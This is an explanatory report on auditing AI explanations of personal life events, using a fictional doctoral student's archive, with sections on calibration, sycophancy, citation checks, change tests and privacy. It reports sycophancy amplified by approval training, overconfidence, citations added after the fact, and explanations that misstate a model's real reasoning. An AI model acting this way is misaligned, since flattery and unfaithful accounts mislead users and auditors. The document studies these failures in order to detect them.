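The gap can be much larger on hard, open-ended problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they excluded problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of resolving each one, and resolved 10% of them.

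| Stated chance of success | Problems | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. But its AUROC was 0.714, so its confidence was still useful for choosing which problems to try first. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible partial argument as a full proof. A model explaining a life could similarly treat a plausible story as an established cause.

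Because the ranking was informative, software could correct the numbers by replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed at similar confidence levels. But this also requires a large set of problems with known results.

### Substitutes for the missing answer key

Researchers have tested the training methods above on trivia, mathematics and factual writing, where someone can check the answers. The table lists four possible substitutes for that check when a model explains a person's life. Using them this way is a proposal, and the experiments below come from other subjects.

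| Substitute | What it could teach | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later events held back from the archive | How strongly the record supports a forecast | A good forecast may rest on signs that caused nothing |
| Simulated lives with known causes | What would have happened without a cause | The simulation's rules may not match real life |
| Single-person experiments | Whether a change affects this person now | They rarely apply to major life events |
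| Expert panels | Which evidence skilled readers consider relevant | Experts can share the same mistake |

Developers could use later events to train a model by ending Maya's archive in February and asking the model for the probability that she resigns by June. Each person has few such events, so developers would need archives from thousands of consenting people. Making forecasts before learning what happened would teach the model not to treat an outcome as inevitable.

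But accurate forecasts do not prove that a model's causal claims are right. Suppose one model attributes Maya's risk of resigning to exhaustion and another to her supervisor's departure, but both put the chance of resignation at 70%. If she resigns, both get a Brier score of 0.09. Their forecasts would differ only if something changed, such as a colleague offering to supervise her. The first model might then lower its forecast to 65% and the second to 25%. Training on what happens after such changes would be more informative, although students who find a new supervisor may already have been more determined to stay.

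A simulation can show what would have happened if one event had been different, which no real archive can. A programmer could write rules for how exhaustion, family illness and supervision affect fictional students, then run each student's life twice, once with the supervisor leaving and once with the supervisor staying, keeping everything else the same. A language model would write diaries and emails based on the first run, leaving out some of the events. The model in training would read these and estimate the chance that the student would have stayed if the supervisor had. The second run would show whether the student stayed.

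A model trained on simulated lives may learn the programmer's assumptions. Suppose departures are decisive in 60% of simulated resignations but only 20% of real ones. A model that always states 60% would get a Brier score of 0.24 in the simulation, where lower is better and no other fixed answer would do better. On real cases it would score 0.32, while a model that always states 20% would score 0.16. Developers could reduce this risk by training on several simulations with different rules and testing on another, unseen one. LifeSentence, a model trained on German life histories, could make the simulated sequences of events more realistic, but it could not show which events caused which.

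Training can produce overconfidence even with correct answers and a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes whose true probabilities they knew. They trained a very simple model with GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. The model learned to state 1% whenever the true chance was below half and 99% whenever it was above.

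The training method GRPO compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by how widely the rewards vary. Once most of the model's estimates are above 50%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. In an experiment, removing the division reduced the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. Overconfidence matters for life events because two people with the same record can have different outcomes.

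The same study also comes closest to testing whether a model can learn from real interventions. The researchers used laboratory results to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. Without the division, its calibration error on alterations it hadn't seen was about 0.04, and it was right 68% of the time. For people, N-of-1 trials could play a similar role. A model could predict whether Maya will sleep longer without caffeine, then learn from the result. But good calibration on questions about caffeine might not carry over to questions about resignations.

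A model rewarded for matching an expert panel would learn to predict the panel's answers. If seven of ten clinicians chose exhaustion as the main cause, the model would learn to assign that explanation a 70% probability, which would measure how popular it is among clinicians rather than how likely it is to be true. Because clinicians often disagree about causes, a panel would be more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a diary entry supports a particular claim.

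### Training on users' approval

Companies have much more data on another signal, whether users like an answer. In a common form of training, people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that model scores highly. If people prefer explanations that flatter them or tie everything together, the assistant can learn to produce more of both. Researchers have mostly studied sycophancy, which is flattery and undue agreement. The same reasoning applies to tidy stories, but the studies below did not test them.

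*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small preference can have a large effect. In its idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that before training, an assistant gives Maya a flattering explanation 30% of the time and a more careful one 70% of the time, and that 55% of raters prefer the flattering one. Under the standard model of such choices, the flattering explanation's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Although raters were almost evenly split, training would make the flattering explanation the more common one. It would appear 54% of the time if β, the weight given to reward, were 5, and 76% if β were 10.

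OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, so the ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

People can also prefer answers that make them less willing to reconsider. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with hypothetical conflicts in which sycophantic replies made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more likely to want to use the AI again.

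Recent evidence suggests that approval is only part of the problem, because it also matters whose choices a company collects and how. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices. In the set with the strongest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a net advantage of 23 percentage points in one set and a net disadvantage of 2 points in another.

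*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models. On three tests, the models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This suggests that a developer can't remove sycophancy just by ignoring approval during training. However, these were small models with published training data, so the results may not apply to companies that train on their own users' ratings.

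Personal information adds to the problem after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An assistant with access to Maya's archive has far more information about her than such a profile contains.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This is easiest to apply when developers know the user's belief is false. If Maya says she left because her father was ill, developers don't know whether the model would be wrong to agree.

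One proposal is to train the model for consistency. Developers could give it two versions of the same archive, one in which Maya blames her father's illness and one in which she blames her supervisor's departure. They would lower the reward if the model's probabilities differed between the versions by more than the change in her statement justified. They would not need to know the true cause, but they would have to judge how much her statement should count as evidence. A model that always gave exhaustion as the cause would pass, so they would need to combine this reward with others that test accuracy.

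## Auditing the explanations

An auditor may have to judge one explanation that an assistant gave Maya, the fictional doctoral student, or a system that writes thousands of them. In both cases, the auditor can check whether the archive supports each claim and whether the explanation changes when the evidence changes, but can't look up the true cause.

### Tracing each claim to a source

The auditor should first split the explanation into claims that can be true or false on their own. "After your supervisor announced plans to leave in November, you began missing lab meetings" contains three claims: that the supervisor announced the plans, that the absences began afterwards and, by implication, that the announcement caused the absences.

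For each claim, the auditor finds a dated source and marks whether it supports the fact, the causal link or neither. For the table, suppose Maya's archive also contains a message she sent to a labmate on 12 October.

| Claim | Dated source | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Your supervisor announced plans to leave in November | Supervisor's email, November | The fact |
| You began missing meetings after that | Calendar, from October | Neither, because the absences began earlier |
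| The announcement made you miss meetings | The same email and calendar | Neither |
| You missed the meeting on 12 October to catch a train to your father | Message to a labmate, 12 October | The causal link, as the reason Maya gave |
| You felt abandoned | None | Neither |

A source can support a causal link by recording a reason, as the message does, or by providing a comparison, such as longer nights while Maya's aunt was caring for her father. A source that shows only that two events happened close together supports those facts but not a causal link between them. The auditor should count facts and causal links separately, because a combined count could look accurate on the strength of ten correct dates even if the one causal link had no support.

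*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, checks whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation is accurate, and whether it is enough to establish the claim. Software can do the first two checks, but the third takes judgement.

Models often fail on sufficiency. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web and checked their citations. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The researchers counted uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true share of supported claims may be somewhat higher.

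More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Personal archives differ from the web, but an explanation that draws on hundreds of diary entries may need more checking than one that draws on five.

A source can also support a claim without having influenced the model. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then finds a document that confirms it. A citation to that document is correct but not faithful, because the model didn't get its answer from it.

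Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this by having Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answer questions and cite one of five passages for each sentence it wrote. They copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited, then asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

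The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets that used Wikipedia, and for 3% on one that used other web pages. The added words repeated part of the claim, which makes some of these citations easier to defend. Three versions of the model that developers had rewarded for finding correct answers did not cite more honestly overall.

A model could do the same with Maya's diary. It might settle on exhaustion as the explanation because it associates doctoral students with burnout, then search for an entry containing the word "tired". The citation would pass a source check even though the entry had played no part in the model's conclusion.

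### Faithful to the model or true of the life

An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what led the model to its answer, and still be wrong about why Maya resigned. For example, a model might rely on the June entries and report this accurately, when June was only a bad month. An unfaithful explanation can also be correct. The model might attribute her resignation to exhaustion by default, cite the June entries afterwards, and happen to be right.

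Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that the usual evidence shows only that models can predict people's decisions and write plausible reasons for them. Even a faithful account of a model's reasoning may not describe how the person decided. Wang says models' explanations should be treated as data to be checked, as psychologists treat people's accounts of their own decisions. This is a reply to the objection that models may not deserve special suspicion because people's accounts are unreliable too. An explanation should pass tests that one invented from the outcome alone would fail.

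One way to test faithfulness is to check whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's answer from a question and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question.

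Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used counterfactual simulation to test 18 models. Each model answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answers for similar profiles, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

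If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the errors, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30. Gains in the study ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve.

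Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a model's self-explanations helped both people and model judges predict its answers to changed questions. The benefit was about twice as large for a weaker model judge as for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without help. It also depended strongly on how the researchers had changed the questions, so an auditor should choose the changes before seeing which ones make the explanations look good.

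The better of the two answers written for Maya includes a prediction that her supervisor's departure would become the stronger explanation if she had often written about leaving and then felt better. The auditor can add several such entries, dated to earlier years, and ask the model again. If the model's probability for exhaustion doesn't fall, the answer misdescribed how the model reached its estimate.

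Asking a model to explain its errors cannot replace this test. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models judged writers' ages, were told the correct answers, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

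### Change tests

In a change test, the auditor edits the archive or the request and checks whether the explanation responds as it should. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides a good method. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times, changed one thing, ran it 30 more times and compared the results. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, which suggests that the original names had caused it.

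The table adapts this method to Maya's archive.

| Test | What the auditor does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Makes the same request 30 times | The main cause and its probability stay roughly the same |
| Reorder | Shuffles the files but keeps every date | Nothing changes |
| Remove key evidence | Deletes the June entries and anything that repeats them | Exhaustion becomes less likely |
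| Change name or gender | Edits names, pronouns and titles throughout | Nothing changes |
| Add an irrelevant event | Inserts a diary entry about buying a kettle | Nothing changes |
| State the opposite outcome | Tells the model that Maya stayed and finished | The model doesn't find this outcome just as predictable |

Repeating the request comes first because it shows how much the answers vary by chance. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. They left out cases in between. This is sensible because, with 30 runs of each version, a 15-point difference can easily arise by chance.

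The auditor also needs an unedited control. Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the added words, and 79% to 90% of the time with them. On its own, the second figure would look like strong evidence that the added words had fooled the model.

An auditor can test whether the model used a piece of evidence by removing it and running the model again. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this with documents, checking whether the answer or its citations change when one document is missing. In the earlier worked example about Maya, removing the June entries should lower the probability of exhaustion from about 62% to 36%, if the model uses the example's assumptions. The auditor also has to delete copies and summaries of the evidence. If an email to a friend repeats what the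 June entries say, deleting only the entries may change nothing, even if the model had relied on them.

Changing Maya's name may not be enough, because her gender may also appear in forms of address, medical records and other people's messages. The auditor should change those details too, and nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues likewise filtered out edits that changed several things at once. If the real archive can't be edited this way, the auditor can use an invented one. This test matters because Raj and colleagues found that models attributed the same success or failure to different causes depending on the person's identity.

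Irrelevant events are worth testing because models often use whatever they receive, as they did with unrelated messages in the AI companion study.

### Stating the opposite outcome

This test shows most directly whether an explanation relies on the record or only on knowing the outcome. The auditor makes two copies of Maya's archive, both ending in February, and removes anything that reveals what happened later. With one copy, the auditor tells the model that she resigned in March, and with the other, that she stayed and finished. In each case, the model explains the outcome and estimates how likely it was, given the record up to February.

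Suppose we tell the model that Maya resigned, and it writes that her wish to leave in June, her missed meetings and her short nights made this 85% likely. When we tell it instead that she finished, it writes that her friend's help and her recovery from an earlier failure made that 80% likely. Each explanation might be convincing on its own. But Maya could not both resign and finish, so the two probabilities should total no more than 100%, and they total 165%. If the model explains both outcomes equally confidently from the same record, it has not used the record to distinguish between them.

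The model can find reasons for both outcomes and still pass. Maya's archive contains reasons to leave and reasons to stay, and a good explanation of either outcome should mention both. A model that gave her a 55% chance of resigning and a 45% chance of finishing would pass, even if it emphasised her friend's help only when explaining why she finished.

Models can be inconsistent in this way even on factual questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of logically opposite questions. In some pairs, the reasoning behind each answer looked coherent, but no single stable rule could have produced both answers. An auditor who read only one answer would have missed the inconsistency.

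The auditor can also withhold the outcome and ask the model for a forecast. If the model gives Maya a 40% chance of resigning but, after being told that she resigned, estimates that the chance had been 85%, the gap measures its hindsight bias.

A model that always blamed exhaustion could pass the repeat, reorder, name and irrelevant-event tests, but it would fail when the auditor removed the evidence for exhaustion. Even a model that passes every test could be wrong about why Maya left, because the archive may not contain the reason.

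### A worked audit of 60 explanations

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant explains life events reliably. Sixty people agree to take part, and the assistant writes one explanation for each. The auditors trace the claims and run the change tests on all 60. Each archive has six versions, including the original, and the assistant explains each version 30 times, which produces 10,800 explanations. To make these easy to compare, the auditors have the assistant choose the main cause from a fixed list and give it a probability.

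Before the audit starts, the auditors write down what counts as failing each test and what the assistant must achieve to pass. It passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of explanations with at least one failure is below 10%. Without a fixed rule, the company could see the results and then choose a standard its assistant meets. The 10% limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a lower one would be reasonable for medical questions.

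The invented results are:

| Failure | Explanations | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated fact has no source | 2 of 60 | 3% | 1% to 11% |
| A stated cause has no support | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Removing key evidence changes nothing | 4 of 60 | 7% | 3% to 16% |
| The explanation makes both outcomes equally likely | 12 of 60 | 20% | 12% to 32% |
| Repeating, reordering or adding an irrelevant event changes the main cause | 5 of 60 | 8% | 4% to 18% |
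| Changing the name or gender changes the main cause | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6% |
| At least one of these | 18 of 60 | 30% | 20% to 43% |

Some explanations failed more than one test, so the first six rows add up to more than 18. The upper end of the last interval is 43%, far above 10%, so the assistant fails the audit. With 60 explanations, the rule would allow only one failure in total, because two would give an interval of about 1% to 11%.

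The result for names and genders is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assistant never makes this mistake. If it did so for 5% of people, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 1 in 22. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases, which gives an upper limit of 5% for 60 cases. The table gives 6% because its method is slightly more cautious when there are no failures. If the assistant had a million users, 5% would be 50,000 people. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the auditors would need no failures in roughly 300 cases.

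The intervals in the table use Wilson's method. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0% to 0% when there are no failures, which wrongly suggests certainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared interval methods on simulated data and found that, even with 100 cases, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one for small tests.

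These methods also assume that the cases are independent. Ten explanations from one person's archive might share the same missing month or misread email. If the 60 explanations came from only six people, they would contain much less information than 60 independent cases, and the intervals would be too narrow. Khan and Bhuyan dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of single claims, and an auditor could resample people instead of single explanations.

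### The limits of model judges

Auditors may want another model to do some of the checking, but a judge's mistakes don't simply average out. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad explanations but also wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. If it flags 27 of 60 explanations, or 45%, the true failure rate is probably much lower. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which for failures is

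true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad explanations the judge flags, here 0.9. Specificity is the share of sound explanations it does not flag, here 0.7. The corrected rate is (0.45 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 25%.

People have to label some explanations themselves to estimate the judge's error rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a judge about this accurate, narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points took about 200 human-labelled cases, even with no limit on how many cases the judge labelled. If an audit covers only 60 explanations, people might as well check them all. A model judge is more useful when there are thousands.

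A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems it assesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one correction for several models without justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias left after correction can make the worse one look better.

Irrelevant labels can influence a judge too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave model judges pairs of summaries and changed only the labels, for example by swapping which summary had supposedly come from a language model. The judges' choices and the reasons they gave shifted towards the labels. The judges did better when they first had to write notes with quotations, which they could not change later, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. An auditor can follow the same steps and hide which company's assistant wrote each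 explanation.

### The limits of human raters

The correction for a judge's errors treats human labels as the truth, but people also disagree about explanations. The two researchers who checked explanations for Zhu and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether an explanation overreached, even with a checklist. The clinicians who rated causal graphs for Gupta and colleagues barely agreed, even after studying detailed definitions of each rating.

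Raters will probably agree more often if the questions are narrow. They may each apply their own standard to "Is this a good explanation?", but they can answer "Does this email give a reason for missing the meeting?" mostly by reading the email. At least two raters should answer separately before discussing disagreements, and the audit should report how often their initial answers matched. Change tests depend less on raters' opinions, because software can compare the causes and probabilities the model chose before and after an edit.

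### Who should do the audit

The company that built the assistant has a reason to prefer a lenient audit, so outsiders should decide what counts as passing and check at least a sample of the results. The auditors should include someone who understands causal evidence and, for questions about health, a clinician. They should not be the people who wrote the system's instructions.

Maya, whose life is in the archive, can recognise a wrong date, a joke that the model took literally or an important event that it missed. But her agreement is only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, so it shouldn't decide whether the system passes.

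Maya can audit a single explanation herself, without confidence intervals, by checking the source of each causal claim, repeating the request in new conversations with memory turned off, and telling the assistant the opposite outcome in one of them. She has better reason to take the explanation seriously if it passes these checks. Even if it fails, she still has the dated facts that passed the source check.

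### Protecting the archive and the people in it

An audit can expose private information to people who would otherwise never see it. Maya can agree to share her own diary, but her father hasn't agreed to disclose his illness, and her friend hasn't agreed to share the emails from that winter. Even short summaries can be sensitive. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories they studied contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health.

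The safest approach is to run the tests where the archive already is, such as on Maya's computer, and send the auditors only the results. Sending the whole archive to a judge model at another company would create a new copy for that company to protect. A human auditor tracing a claim usually needs only the cited passage and a few entries around it. To check a claim that something is missing, such as messages from recruiters, software can search the whole mailbox and report the number of matches.

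Before auditors read any passages, software can replace names with roles such as "supervisor" and "father", and move all dates by the same number of days. This keeps the order and spacing of events, though it hides holidays and university terms that may matter. Someone should check the edits by hand, because when Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o identify personal data, its labels matched human labels only 74% of the time on average. The auditors should also generate the explanation again from the edited archive, because replacing names could change the explanation.

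Published results can also identify people. In a small department, a table showing one failure among three students whose supervisors had left could be enough. Invented archives avoid most of these problems and suit tests that change a name or gender, but they can't show how a system handles the gaps and contradictions in real archives.

### Rights of access and correction

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues used this right to get files containing their conversations, message times and details of the models used. The researchers could use these files to match each stored memory to the message that had triggered it. Maya could use such a file to find out when an assistant first recorded that she left because of her father's illness.

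The right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so a company may withhold some material about other people. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal activities, which usually include reading one's own old emails. But an outside auditor who handles the same emails for a company must normally follow the regulation.

People can also require a company to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, for example by adding a statement of their own. This works well for a wrong date but is harder to apply to a claim like "she left because she was exhausted", because it may be impossible to disprove. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's highest court ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, but that the right to correction doesn't allow candidates to change wrong answers afterwards.

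By similar reasoning, a model's stored opinion about Maya is probably her personal data, but she may not be able to make a company replace it with the explanation she prefers. She would have a stronger case for making the company label it as an inference and add her own account. In some circumstances, she could also have it erased. California law gives residents comparable rights to see, correct and delete the data that many businesses hold about them, but the United States has no general federal law of this kind.

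Users can often change what an assistant remembers without a legal request. ChatGPT, for example, lets them review, change and delete its memories. But deleting one entry may leave others that the assistant derived from it. After making a correction, Maya should ask the original question again in a new conversation to see whether the old claim comes back.
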